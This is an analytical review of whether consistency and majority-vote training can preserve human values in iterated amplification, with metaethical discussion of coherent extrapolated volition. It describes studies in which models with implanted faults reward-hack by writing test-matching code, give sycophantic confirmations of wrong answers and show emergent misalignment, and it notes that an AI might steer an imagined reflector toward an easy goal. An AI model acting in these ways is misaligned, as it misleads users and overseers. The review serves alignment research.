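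Their theory would predict a collapse if a common direction did emerge. Once a model has even a slight tendency to answer 0 regardless of the question, every vote that 0 wins pushes the model further in that direction, and no batch size cancels the effect. The theory also implies that reusing the same questions is risky because their errors can accumulate. Rahman and colleagues' science model had gone through its pool of 1,024 training questions about 30 times when it collapsed.

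### An early race between two answers

A similar problem occurs with individual questions. *The Race Is Decided Early!* studies how a model settles on one answer to a question during majority-vote training. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) used three models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and multiple-choice questions with ten options. They counted a question as decided once one letter reached a probability of 95 per cent. In the groups of questions they kept training on for 300 steps, 1,792 questions were decided, and none later changed to another answer.

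Real training uses small samples, so the answer that starts ahead can lose by chance, even though the three-vote formula suggests it will always win. If a model answers B 52 per cent of the time and D 48 per cent, a vote of eight samples goes to D about 46 per cent of the time, with ties settled at random. When D wins a vote, it becomes more likely in the next round. A few early wins can therefore put D ahead, after which its lead grows.

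For the simplest case, in which each answer has its own adjustable score, Hwang and colleagues derived the odds. Let ζ be the initial gap between the scores of the two leading answers, η the size of a training step and σ the amount of noise that the votes contribute. With small steps, the runner-up wins with probability

$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\zeta}{\sqrt{\eta}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An exact tie gives each answer an even chance. Smaller steps make luck less important and the initial leader more likely to win, which is only an advantage if the leader is right. For the smaller Qwen model, the leader was wrong and the runner-up right on 113 of the 500 questions.

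In a real network, the answers share parameters, which changes the odds a lot. As training lowers the probability of the unpopular options, it also lowers that of whichever leading answer has more in common with them, so the answer that was ahead can lose even without bad luck. Before training began, the researchers ran a simulation that included this effect, and it predicted the winners better than a statistical model fitted to the actual results. A quicker formula based on the same idea did almost as well on questions where no third option competed with the two leaders, while a formula that ignored the effect failed badly.

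Questions also interfere with one another. When a model trained on 64 questions together, the initially leading answer won on 68 per cent of them, compared with 83 per cent when the model trained on each question alone. This agrees with Wilson and colleagues' finding that the answer to a question changes mostly because of training on its neighbours, but it also means that the final answer can depend on which other questions are in the batch. These experiments covered only single-letter answers from fairly small models, so they may not describe long chains of reasoning. They do suggest that such predictions can identify in advance the questions whose outcome is still open, so an overseer could direct scarce human attention to those.

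### From votes to sub-agents

When H asks ten copies of A the same question in iterated amplification, H is taking ten samples from one model. If A wrongly believes that 500 grams of salt dissolve in a litre of water, the copies will agree on 500 grams. Their agreement rules out a slip that one copy made by chance, but it doesn't reveal a mistake that all of them make, which is the kind H most needs to catch. Using different models as assistants would help only as far as their mistakes differ.

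The result about batches is more encouraging. Distillation trains the next agent on many questions at once. If the amplified system's mistakes are specific to single questions, they should largely cancel, and the new agent's answers could be better than the ones it learned from. Wilson and colleagues measured reinforcement learning, not imitation, but they note that the same averaging occurs in ordinary supervised learning.

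Errors from H's own habits are different, because those habits shape how H splits every question. If H never asks whether a source has a motive to mislead, the omission biases thousands of answers in the same direction, as the length rule did. Any blind spot that the copies share has the same effect. Distillation would reproduce these errors, and more training questions wouldn't average them out.

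A more basic difference is that the experiments vote on complete answers, whereas sub-agents usually work on different parts of a question, so there is no majority to take and their mistakes add up. If each sub-answer is right 95 per cent of the time and the final answer needs all ten, the final answer is right only 60 per cent of the time. H could ask three copies each sub-question and take the majority answer. If the copies made independent mistakes, that would raise the figure to 93 per cent. But if half of the mistakes are ones that every copy makes, it rises only to 76 per cent, and adding more copies can't raise it above 78 per cent.

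Splitting a question allows a check that repeated sampling doesn't. H can ask for the same fact in two ways, for instance how much salt dissolves in a litre of water and what percentage of the weight of saturated brine is salt. The correct answers (about 360 grams and 26 per cent) must be consistent with each other. Copies that all get one answer wrong may still get the other right, so a mismatch can expose an error they share. The check won't expose the error if the copies learned both figures from the same bad source.

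H also makes the crudest kind of collapse less likely. In amplification, the agent learns to match H's answers, and H would be unlikely to accept that 0 grams of sugar make a sweet solution. This protection weakens when a trained model replaces H, or when the tree of questions is so large that no person reads most of the replies. The model that worked out 68.4 grams but answered 0 is a problem here because a sub-agent normally passes on its conclusion without its working, and distillation trains only on the question and the final answer.

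Early stopping was the most reliable remedy, and it worked because true answers were available for 1 per cent of DAPO, about 174 problems. An amplified system could have a similar set of test questions. But people can give trustworthy answers mainly to questions they find manageable, so a shared error on harder questions could grow for many rounds without affecting the score.

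## What training for agreement does to a model's conduct

Scores in maths and science don't show whether training for agreement makes a model more honest or more inclined to tell people what they want to hear. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute measured such conduct directly by giving models known faults, training the models to be more consistent, and then measuring the faults again.

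They use *consistency training* to mean any procedure that pushes a model towards similar outputs, across related questions or repeated samples, without anyone supplying the right answers. Majority-vote reward is one such procedure, though they did not test it.

### Models with implanted faults

Africa and Mani made 108 flawed models. They gave each of four faults to five models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, repeating the process with five random seeds, and once to each of two models with 70 billion. The faults were:

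- Reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task, for instance by writing code that only returns the answers the tests expect.
- Emergent misalignment, in which narrow training leads to broad misbehaviour. The models learned to give subtly risky financial advice, and then answered open questions such as what they would do as ruler of the world.
- Spurious correlation, or reliance on a shortcut. In the training data, restaurant reviews that mentioned "ambiance" were positive. In the test data they were not.
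- Sycophancy, here agreeing with a user who is wrong. The models saw about 20 problems in which a user gave the correct greatest common divisor of two numbers and the assistant confirmed it. They went on to confirm wrong answers too.

Implanting the fault was the first of three phases. In the second, the flawed model answered new prompts, and a consistency method turned its answers into training examples. In the third, the model trained on those examples and was tested again for the fault. In one case, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model hacked rewards about 76 per cent of the time after the first phase. It then answered each of 500 new prompts three times and trained on its most confident answer to each.

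| Method | What the model learns to reproduce |
|---|---|
| Self-confidence | The one of its three answers that it gave the highest average probability |
| Diverse decoding | The best of three answers generated in different ways, as ranked by a separate small model |
| Multi-view consistency | Its ordinary answer, kept only if it matches the one it gives in another format |
| Self-refinement | Its own revision of a first draft |
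| Self-rewarding | Its answer, preceded by the score it gave that answer |
| Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) | The answer it gives without a misleading cue, when the cue is present |
| Activation consistency training (ACT) | Its internal activity without the cue, when the cue is present |

Two of these methods are not fully self-contained. Diverse decoding relies on an outside ranker, and multi-view consistency uses GPT-4o-mini to check whether two answers match.

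### Which faults fell and which rose

| Fault | Average rate before | Runs in which it fell | Average change, first five methods | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76% | 111 of 175 | −9.1 | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | 18% | 115 of 160 | −1.8 | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Spurious correlation | 40% | 86 of 173 | −0.3 | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 78% | 43 of 174 | +4.2 | +18.8 | +10.0 |

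The changes are in percentage points. Reward hacking and sycophancy started at almost the same rate but moved in opposite directions, so the three-vote formula, in which common faults grow and rare ones die out, can't alone explain the result.

Sycophancy is also more worrying than cheating in iterated amplification, because H can often spot a copy that cheats on a task, but one that confirms whatever H already believes looks like a good assistant.

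The averages combine very different results from different models. Sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 8B but hardly changed in the version already trained to follow instructions. At 70 billion parameters, reward hacking rose in all ten runs, by 23 points on average, while emergent misalignment fell in all ten. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models cheat more coherently, but ten runs with one seed are too few to test that.

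The significance tests probably overstate how certain the pattern is. They treat the 174 sycophancy runs as independent, but up to seven runs started from the same flawed model, which is the same problem as correlated jurors. Runs with no change also count as runs in which the fault didn't decrease.

The striking figures for ACT and BCT may mean that the models lost most of their abilities and could no longer cheat. On MMLU, a general knowledge test where guessing scores 25 per cent, models scored 28 per cent after ACT and 26 per cent after BCT, compared with 52 or 53 per cent after the other methods. This explanation is only a suspicion, because the paper's averages by method and by model don't agree.

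Earlier work found that ACT and BCT *reduce* sycophancy in ordinary models. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to the answers the model is trained to copy. An ordinary model usually answers honestly when there is no misleading cue, so training teaches it to answer honestly when there is a cue too. Their flawed models were often sycophantic even without a cue.

### When choosing the best answer makes a fault more common

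Several common training methods generate a number of answers and keep the one with the highest score. Africa and Mani worked out when this makes a fault more frequent. Let η(s) be the probability that an answer with score s shows the fault. If S is the score of one random answer and S₍ₖ₎ the highest of k independent ones, the rates are

$$\text{one answer: } \; \mathbb{E}[\eta(S)] \qquad\qquad \text{best of } k: \; \mathbb{E}[\eta(S_{(k)})]$$

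The best of k answers tends to score higher than a single answer, because it falls below a given score only if all k do. Choosing the highest-scoring answer therefore makes the fault more common if the fault becomes more likely as the score rises, with a stronger effect for larger k, and rarer if the fault becomes less likely.

Suppose, to invent an example, that half of a model's answers sound confident and get a high score, and half sound hesitant and get a low one. The confident answers flatter the user 60 per cent of the time and the hesitant ones 20 per cent, so a single answer flatters 40 per cent of the time. The best of three is hesitant only if all three are, which happens one time in eight. The rate of flattery becomes

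$$\tfrac{7}{8}\times 0.6 + \tfrac{1}{8}\times 0.2 = 0.55$$

If the two rates of flattery were swapped, it would fall from 40 to 25 per cent, and if they were equal, choosing would make no difference.

If the model now learns to sound confident in seven of every eight answers and the process repeats, the share of answers that flatter rises to just under 60 per cent. It stays there unless training also changes how often confident answers flatter. One round would reveal most of the damage if the share levels off this way, but not if the model keeps finding new answers that score higher.

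The proposition's heading uses "iff", but the proof shows only that a steady relationship between score and fault is sufficient. It isn't necessary. For example, if low, middling and high scores are equally common and have fault rates of 30, 20 and 60 per cent, the relationship isn't steady, but taking the higher-scoring of two answers still raises the fault rate from 37 to 43 per cent.

Developers can apply the rule before training by sorting a sample of answers by score and counting the faults in each score band. When Africa and Mani did this, they found that the relationship between score and faults was mostly weak. In the instruction-trained 70-billion-parameter model, the rate of reward hacking varied only between 47 and 56 per cent across ten score bands. Choosing answers by score could change such a rate by a few points at most, much less than many of the changes they had measured.

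### The same training without any selection

To find out what else might be responsible, they varied the number of answers per prompt from 1 to 16 in one test on reward hacking. With a single answer there is nothing to choose between, but reward hacking still fell by 15 to 22 per cent of its starting rate. For each of the three methods tested, this was the best result or close to it.

In a control called greedy self-training, the model answers each prompt once, taking the most probable next word at every step, and then trains on those answers without scoring, filtering or comparing them. Reward hacking fell in 14 of 20 runs, by 7.1 points on average, and emergent misalignment fell in 16 of 20, by 0.8 points. These results are close to the averages for the consistency methods, so much of the improvement apparently came from training on the model's own output, whether or not that output agreed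 with anything. Diverse decoding reduced reward hacking far more than the control did, by 27.7 points, but with help from an outside ranker.

Training a model on its most probable answers could weaken a fault that takes many forms. Suppose a model cheats 60 per cent of the time, in six different ways that each appear 10 per cent of the time, and otherwise gives one standard honest answer. The honest answer is the most probable, at 40 per cent, so the model would learn to stop cheating. If the model instead flattered 60 per cent of the time, always in the same words, the flattering answer would be the most probable and training would reinforce it.

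Africa and Mani offer an explanation along these lines, describing reward hacking as brittle and sycophancy as coherent. They found that the training answers of an 8-billion and a 70-billion-parameter model differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This evidence is indirect because it compares two models rather than repeated answers from one. The control doesn't fit the explanation very well either. Greedy self-training should have strengthened a coherent fault, but sycophancy fell by 0.7 points on average. It fell in only 6 of the 20 runs.

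Their results cast doubt on their conclusion that scoring and selection cause the increase in sycophancy. ACT and BCT raised sycophancy most, followed by self-refinement (7.8 points) and self-rewarding (6.0 points), and none of these four methods chooses between answers. Sycophancy fell slightly with diverse decoding, which does choose between them.

Multi-view consistency allows a better comparison with the control. Both use the most probable answer, and the main difference is that multi-view consistency discards answers that change with the format. On matched models, it raised sycophancy by 7.2 points more than the control did. If flattering answers change with the format less often than honest corrections do, this filter would remove honest answers and keep flattering ones. The result is only just significant (p = 0.042) and was one of many comparisons, but it is the study's most direct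 evidence that agreement can make a fault worse.

Another result suggests that tests for a single fault can miss harm elsewhere. The average score on StrongREJECT, which measures how far a model complies with harmful requests, rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after consistency training, and scores rose in 489 of 494 runs. Africa and Mani treat the increase as a warning in the main text, but in one passage of the appendix they treat higher scores as safer.

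### Labels that predict one another

Results are better when researchers use consistency to draw out a judgement the model can already make. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, whose results on school maths came up earlier, does this with internal coherence maximization (ICM). ICM labels a set of claims true or false, or picks the better of two replies, without any human labels.

ICM looks for labels that fit together in two respects. Each label should be easy for the model to predict from all the others, and no two labels should contradict each other. If D is the whole set of labelled examples, the score is

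$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all other labelled examples}\big) \;-\; (\text{number of contradictions})$$

where yᵢ is the label of example xᵢ and α sets the balance between the two parts. Take the claims "lying is more harmless than honesty" and "writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on tests", along with the reverse of each. Marking honesty and correct code as more harmless gives four labels that express one idea, so a model that knows the idea can predict any of them from the rest.

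Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the researchers use a step-by-step search:

1. Give random labels to about eight examples.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model finds most likely, given the current labels.
3. Repair any contradictions, if necessary by changing older labels.
4. Keep the change if the score U goes up. If U goes down, keep it with a probability that shrinks as the search goes on.

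The last rule stops the search from getting stuck early. With the paper's settings, a change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61 per cent chance of being accepted at the first step and about a 2 per cent chance after a thousand. The search typically needs two to four steps per example. Even when all the starting labels were wrong, accuracy dropped only moderately, because later steps corrected those labels.

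The researchers tested helpfulness and harmlessness with Alpaca, a set of requests with two replies each. A Llama model trained on ICM's labels picked the better reply, as judged by the majority of four people, 68.0 per cent of the time, compared with 65.5 per cent for one trained on labels from individual people. The model's own labels were therefore a slightly better guide to common opinion than one person's labels, but this result does not measure faithfulness to a particular H.

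The researchers also had a Claude 4 Sonnet model label 5,000 pairs of replies in this way, trained a reward model on the labels, and used it to train an assistant. On average, the assistant matched one trained with high-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. However, the judge was another of Anthropic's reward models.

The rule against contradictions can be essential. Without it, the search on Alpaca almost always ended with the same label on every example, much like the majority-vote models that gave one answer to everything. People have to supply both this rule and the description of the task.

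### When the model finds the wrong idea

The researchers designed a task to make ICM fail. They imagined someone who likes poems about the sun, made pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the word "sun", and asked the model which was better. ICM did no better than guessing. A model can't find a preference by making its labels consistent with each other if nothing in its training connects that preference with the question. As in the chains of Bayesian learners, whatever is peculiar to H would be lost first.

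Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as its joint probability, which is the probability of the first answer times that of the second given the first, and so on. They argue that the apparently missing supervision comes from the model's original training. Under their theorem, the model whose probabilities come closest to the process that generates the true answers has the best worst-case guarantee of accuracy. The theorem assumes that some true labels are available, and its extension to cases with no labels is partly conjecture.

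Qiu and colleagues treat ICM as a close relative of their method, but the difference can matter. Suppose a model assigns a 90 per cent probability that the labels in a set track truth and 10 per cent that they track flattery, and either hypothesis determines every label. The joint probability of the truthful labels is then nine times that of the flattering ones. ICM's score is the same for both, because once most of the labels are in place, each remaining one is certain under either hypothesis. But the joint probability is a better guide only if the model's initial guess is right, since with the odds reversed it would be nine times higher for the flattering labels.

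In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested how elicitation methods perform when another idea is more prominent than the one they are meant to elicit. They gave a model maths problems with one right and one wrong solution, and had a character in the prompt agree with one of the two at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. When they asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the speaker's political leaning better than the facts.

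Instead of ICM, Canavan and colleagues tested a method that needs less compute, in which the model labels the examples repeatedly, each time using its previous labels as a guide. *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, had compared such methods with ICM on ICM's original datasets, and according to Canavan and colleagues the labels were about as accurate. ICM therefore probably has the same weakness, but the evidence is indirect, and Canavan and colleagues didn't try any method that retrains the model.

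The methods also failed to show when a question had no definite answer. On a mix of maths solutions and political value judgements, they were about as confident about the politics as about the maths. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures would go unnoticed in real use, because people need these methods where they have no true labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* likewise leaves it to people to check that the model has understood a principle as they meant it.

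### What a test of repeated amplification would need

None of these experiments used iterated amplification. In the study by Africa and Mani, a single model answered whole questions, was trained once on the results, and had no H to correct it. The model's faults were artificial, and the study measured sycophancy with one kind of arithmetic problem. Africa and Mani did not test models that deceive people in pursuit of a hidden aim.

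Dividing the work could change the result for sycophancy in particular. When a user says that the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 is 14, a sycophantic model may agree. If H asks a copy only to work out the greatest common divisor, the copy sees no opinion to agree with and has to calculate the answer, which is 7. But H could also pass on the user's opinion by asking ten copies to confirm that the answer is 14, and their agreement would then be no evidence that it is right. A useful experiment would compare an H who removes such cues with one who leaves them in.

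It would also need several rounds. Africa and Mani report that training an 8-billion-parameter model took about 20 minutes and generating its examples took 30 to 90 minutes, so ten rounds of their procedure would take roughly 8 to 18 hours on two processors. Using groups of sub-agents would multiply the time needed to generate examples, but the number of rounds is not a serious obstacle.

Measuring small changes reliably is harder. Results for sycophancy varied by about 14 points from run to run, so the average of 25 runs is accurate only to within 6 points either way. A fault that grew by 2 points a round would go unnoticed in a single round but could grow by 20 points over ten.

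Each chain should have a control chain in which a single copy trains on its own answers with the same sampling settings. Otherwise, researchers might credit H's corrections with an improvement that any training on the model's own output would have produced. They should also track general ability, so that they don't mistake a loss of ability for better conduct.

Finally, the test questions must stay outside the training loop. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, warn that a model and whatever evaluates it can adapt to each other while performance by independent standards stagnates or declines. H would therefore have to answer a set of questions before the first round, without help from any copy, and the researchers would have to keep those answers out of training. For arithmetic they could use the correct answers, but for a question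 about which risks a city should accept, H's unaided answer may not be what H would say after more thought.

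## Agreement on values when there is no answer to check against

If H answers a question about values today and gives a different answer after a year's thought, most people would trust the later answer. Philosophers disagree about why, and their disagreement affects how well the comparison with Go fits. A game of Go has a winner whatever the players believe. If moral questions also have answers that don't depend on what anyone believes, H's settled view is only evidence about them and may be mistaken. But perhaps an answer is right only because H would reach it by thinking well, in which case a view that had settled under good conditions couldn't be wrong.

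### What makes a moral answer right

Moral realists think some acts are wrong no matter what anyone would conclude about them, even with unlimited time to think. If realists are correct, Yudkowsky's Go network is a fair analogy for moral reflection. A civilisation could argue for a thousand years, reach full agreement and still be mistaken, just as the network could settle on a mediocre move.

Even if moral realism is correct, it doesn't supply a training signal. Anyone who knows the rules can score a finished game of Go, but nobody can see or measure a moral truth. The only known way to look for one is more moral reasoning, so H can only check one judgement against another.

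Several other theories make the judgement itself the standard. In Roderick Firth's *ideal-observer theory* (1952), an act is right if it would win the approval of someone who knew all the facts, could imagine them vividly and had no stake in the outcome. David Lewis (1989) proposed a *dispositional* theory, in which something has value if we would want to desire it once we had imagined it as fully as possible. Constructivists hold that the right answers are those that follow from what a person already values. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an article from a website on AI alignment, interprets "What is right?" as a question about where our present way of making decisions would lead if we knew more, heard more arguments or had more self-control.

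John Rawls's *reflective equilibrium* (1971) often comes up in the same discussions. One begins with judgements one is confident about, such as that slavery is unjust, and looks for principles that explain them. When a principle and a judgement conflict, one revises whichever seems less secure, and continues until they all fit together. A realist can use this method as the best available way of finding out the truth. It supports a non-realist theory only if one adds that nothing beyond this fit makes the result right.

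The difference is easy to write down. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* defines the value of a possible world w as how good the speaker would judge it to be after ideal reflection. If Jₜ(w) is H's judgement of w after t years of thought under good conditions, then

$$U_H(w) = \lim_{t\to\infty} J_t(w)$$

A realist would treat the limit as an estimate of something else. If the limit is the definition, H's final judgement is automatically correct, provided that H's judgements settle. The equivalent in Go would be a rule that the winner is whichever player the network rates as having played better after enough steps. A network that favours captures would then be playing well under that rule. Yudkowsky's observation that the network has only its settled evaluation to go by would still be true, but it would no longer be an objection to the network's aims.

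However, this protects only the end point of ideal reflection, and a real group of copies may stop somewhere else. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, when it is actually in box B. Ten copies of Fred would all ask for box A, but their agreement would not show what he wants, since he would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was. So ideal-reflection theories weaken the comparison with Go by changing the standard, but H still needs a way to tell whether the group has met it.

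### When the order of arguments decides the outcome

H's final judgements may also depend on how H reaches them. Suppose H is deciding whether a bus network should aim for the greatest total benefit or help the worst-off passengers first. H keeps a running score that starts at 0. An argument for total benefit adds 1 and an argument for the worst-off subtracts 1, except that H gives half weight to an argument against the side that is ahead.

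If the two arguments alternate and the one for total benefit comes first, the score runs 1, 0.5, 1.5, 1, 2, 1.5 and keeps rising overall. If the other comes first, the signs are reversed and the score keeps falling overall. H considers the same arguments equally often in both cases, and thinking for longer only makes H more certain.

Designers could test whether the order of the arguments determines H's conclusion by giving half the copies of H the arguments in one order and half in the other. If order determines the conclusion, the copies will split evenly. If they agree, the order probably didn't matter. But if all the copies read the same briefing, they will agree in either case. Agreement about values is therefore more informative when designers deliberately vary how each copy reaches its view.

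Not everything can be varied, because somebody has to decide which routes count as reflection. One critic of the whole approach remarked that, to make Fred wiser, one person would send him to a website about rationality and another would send him to church. Arbital excludes arguments that "hack" the listener's brain. That rules out cousin_it's self-copying text, but much ordinary persuasion is harder to classify.

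Yudkowsky accepts that people can't define wisdom as whatever they would call wisdom if they were wiser. He suggests asking how people would define it if they knew more and thought faster, then applying their definition and repeating until the answer stops changing. This avoids the circular definition but still leads to a fixed point, and a different starting point may lead to a different one.

A defender of ideal reflection can say, roughly as Yudkowsky does, that every stable end point is acceptable. He allows that different starting definitions may lead to different final ones, each the best by its own criterion, and he doesn't mind as long as people end up in "a Nice Place to Live". This seems reasonable if the end points differ in taste or custom. But if one of them permits slavery, "nice" has to exclude it, and that judgement comes from outside that end point. A more cautious defender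 would count only the conclusions that all the end points share, which avoids choosing between them but leaves many questions unanswered.

### Fanatics and accidents

A person can also reach a stable, consistent view by giving up doubt. Sharon Street, a constructivist, accepts that a perfectly coherent tyrant who cared only about making others suffer would have reason to do so. Many people find this so implausible that they reject the theory. Firth's ideal observer can't be such a tyrant, because he has no stake in the outcome and is normal in other respects. Firth's theory gives a better result because it sets these conditions on the observer, and a process that checked only for convergence would accept the tyrant. Similarly, training for consistency can make a fault such as sycophancy more common.

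Many fanatics' views depend on factual beliefs that better information would correct. Yudkowsky imagines terrorists who are building a very powerful AI and are careful enough to fear their own mistakes. They ask what advice they could give an atheist building the same machine so that even he wouldn't ruin the future. He would ignore advice to obey their scripture, but they could usefully tell him to rely on what he would conclude if he knew more and had thought for longer, and to include the rest of humanity. If this advice could rescue someone they consider deeply mistaken, they have a reason to follow it themselves. The argument is good, but it wouldn't persuade a fanatic who never considers that he might be wrong.

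In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, Armstrong describes a human, H, who resolves contradictions between their values along the way and could end up with different values as a result. H might be a believer who chooses not to endorse doubt, or a utilitarian who keeps valuing pleasure but stops valuing preferences. H might also lose a value by not thinking of it when making a key decision. Armstrong suspects that the helpers may be unable to give neutral answers, since any way of summarising the options would change what H prefers.

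Someone, evidently Christiano, replied that he didn't immediately see why inconsistent values in particular were a problem for corrigibility. Armstrong answered that inconsistent values leave the task without a proper definition.

Contradictions in H's values don't by themselves make those values impossible to preserve. People often settle such conflicts by accident, through an illness in the family or a book they happen to read, and we don't usually say they have betrayed their earlier values. Several resolutions may be equally faithful to H, but ideal-reflection theories count only those H would reach under good conditions. They exclude resolutions that depend on H forgetting a value in a hurry or being swayed by the wording of a summary. Accidental resolutions also matter more in iterated amplification than in one person's life, because training copies them into every later agent, and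 people who never shared H's view may have to live with the result.

### One long life or many short ones

Christiano's claim about convergence covered people who have only a short time, but the length of time may matter a lot for questions about values. H could spend 50 years on a question, or 18,250 copies of H could spend a day each, for the same total time.

Yudkowsky wants extrapolation to include the changes that come with growing up. He describes adding knowledge to someone's mind, having them think for a year, and seeing what they believe after growing up for 50 more years. He also wants them to grow up among other people, because their views would develop differently alone in a padded cell. H would change over those 50 years, perhaps by raising children or by seeing a policy H admired do harm. The one-day copies don't grow up in this sense, because each begins with H's character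 and opinions as they were on the first morning and passes on only its notes.

The group still meets some of the conditions of ideal reflection. It can hear more arguments than H could, correct factual errors like Fred's and test a principle against thousands of cases. Much of Rawls's method can be divided among copies, since one can judge a single case while others look for principles that fit the judgements. When a principle and a judgement conflict, deciding which to give up is harder, because it depends on how much else rests on each, and no copy has seen all the principles and judgements. The group does worst by Lewis's standard, because reading a summary of a way of life is a poor substitute for being fully acquainted with it.

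At best, then, the group reaches a better informed and more consistent version of H's present judgement. Some people would prefer that to whatever H might believe after centuries. Yudkowsky uses *distance* for how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as they are now, and he distrusts distant wishes as instructions. In his example, there is an 80 per cent chance that our remote future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this might justify protecting today's cheesecakes but not filling people's lives with them. Copies that start each day as the present H have less opportunity to drift that far. In iterated amplification, though, most of the helpers are trained agents, and their values can drift through distillation.

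Yudkowsky's two other measures are *spread*, how random or unpredictable an extrapolated wish is, and *muddle*, how far it contradicts itself. His example of muddle is a person who would refuse a banana if they had one and complain if they didn't. Agreement among copies indicates low spread, but it is little evidence about muddle or distance, because all the copies could share the same contradiction or agree on something that the present H would find incomprehensible.

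### Two goals defined by ideal reflection

Yudkowsky devised these measures for *coherent extrapolated volition*, his 2004 proposal for what a very powerful AI should do. The AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. It would then act on the wishes they would share. The strength of a wish would count as well as the number of people who held it, so a firm preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might balance a weak and muddled preference held by 60 per cent. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Where the predictions diverged, it would leave options open and wait for people to decide. If the predictions as a whole were too chaotic, it would stop or call a programmer.

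By the time he released the essay, Yudkowsky had demoted the rules about degrees of agreement. He feared that requiring wide consensus for every large change might prevent people from ever replacing the first version of the system with a better one. His later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* keeps the basic restriction, limiting the AI to what most people, extrapolated in this way, would predictably want in common.

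Yudkowsky also recognised that people might agree on something terrible. If 80 per cent of them remained selfish even after extrapolation, they might let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them. He considered this a real possibility but refused to prevent it by writing in a list of rights, because that would replace humanity's judgement with the programmers'. He suggested a *Last Judge* as a possible safeguard, a person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no.

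The judge's verdict is the closest the proposal comes to the result of a Go game, because it is a single verdict from outside the process. But the judge can be wrong. Yudkowsky points out that even most abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from marriages between black and white people if they had been shown the America of 2000. A judge with today's views might veto moral progress, but one who had gone through the same reflection as everyone else would no longer be an independent check.

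Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, is compatible with his 2018 objection to a system that has only its own settled opinion to go by. They can seem to conflict, especially since he told a mailing list in June 2004 that the collective volition is not something external that a separate AI tries to satisfy. But convergence determines only the *aim* in his proposal. What people would converge on is a question of fact, and he assumes an AI already competent enough to estimate the answer. In iterated amplification, the group's judgement has to supply the competence as well, and the Go argument still applies there.

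Before he developed iterated amplification, Christiano had also defined an AI's goal in terms of human reflection. *Indirect normativity*, on the EA Forum, uses the term for specifying an AI's values indirectly, for example as what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, made the idea precise. As *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* explains, the designers would make a mathematical model of one human brain and specify an environment in which it would reflect on the good for centuries. The AI's goal would be whatever utility function (a rule that assigns a value to each possible outcome) the modeled brain came up with.

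Nobody has to run this model. The definition is like "the number of primes below $2^{2^{100}}$", which specifies an exact number that is very hard to calculate. The AI would act on its best estimate of what the brain would say.

Commenters pointed out that a village fool would presumably fail at the task, and that nobody knows how intelligent the person has to be. They also noted that the AI might influence the imagined person into choosing a goal that is easy to achieve. One proposed remedy was to have the model deliver its result blindly, with no input from the AI. Iterated amplification can't use that remedy, because H relies on the agents for information. Christiano didn't consider the formalisation an adequate solution to controlling AI. He claimed only that, to his knowledge, it was the first precisely specified goal to meet the "not terrible" bar, meaning that pursuing it without restrictions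 would not obviously lead to terrible consequences.

| | Coherent extrapolated volition | Indirect normativity (2012) | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose judgement counts | Everyone now living | One person | H |
| What improves the judgement | Knowledge, better character and growing up together | Centuries of imagined reflection | Short tasks shared between H and copies of the agent |
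| How the AI learns the result | By predicting it | By estimating it | By training on the group's actual answers |
| What happens when lines of thought diverge | The AI waits or stops | The person reflecting has to resolve it | H chooses, using what the copies report |

Only Yudkowsky's proposal treats disagreement as a reason not to act. According to a comment on *25 min talk on metaethical AI with questions from Stuart*, the 2012 design has a different advantage because it assumes less about what morality is. The imagined brain could consider moral realism along with everything else and choose a goal accordingly. But the same commenter thought that people's moral views depend heavily on their surroundings, particularly on what wins them status. If so, whoever designs the environment for those centuries of reflection partly determines the conclusion.

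### Acting before anyone knows the answer

Iterated amplification might not need to find out what values anyone would end up with after reflection. Christiano's fallback is the agent described earlier, which has only a basic grasp of what people want. It would avoid doing anything terrible, leave people in control and learn the rest later, for instance by interacting with them over a long period.

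This fallback is attractive whichever theory of morality is true. A realist wants people to survive long enough to discover the moral facts, and someone who thinks ideal reflection makes answers right wants the reflection to continue. Even if reflection can lead people to several different conclusions, nearly all of them would still consider the loss of a city's water supply a disaster, however much they disagreed about how to run its bus services. The fallback also resembles Yudkowsky's rule that warnings need less agreement than instructions.

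People don't always agree about what is terrible. Yudkowsky expects later generations to be horrified by some practice that seems normal now, and his candidates include keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school. An agent with only today's idea of "terrible" would help such a practice continue. It would also help a user who never wants to reconsider anything, since that user is still in control. Waiting can also allow permanent losses, such as the extinction of a species.

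With the fallback, H's opinion about the interests of future people could shift slightly in each round of training without much harm, as long as later agents still treat the question as unsettled. It may be hard to preserve that uncertainty when distillation consists of thousands of questions with definite answers. The elicitation methods described earlier already had difficulty recognising open questions.

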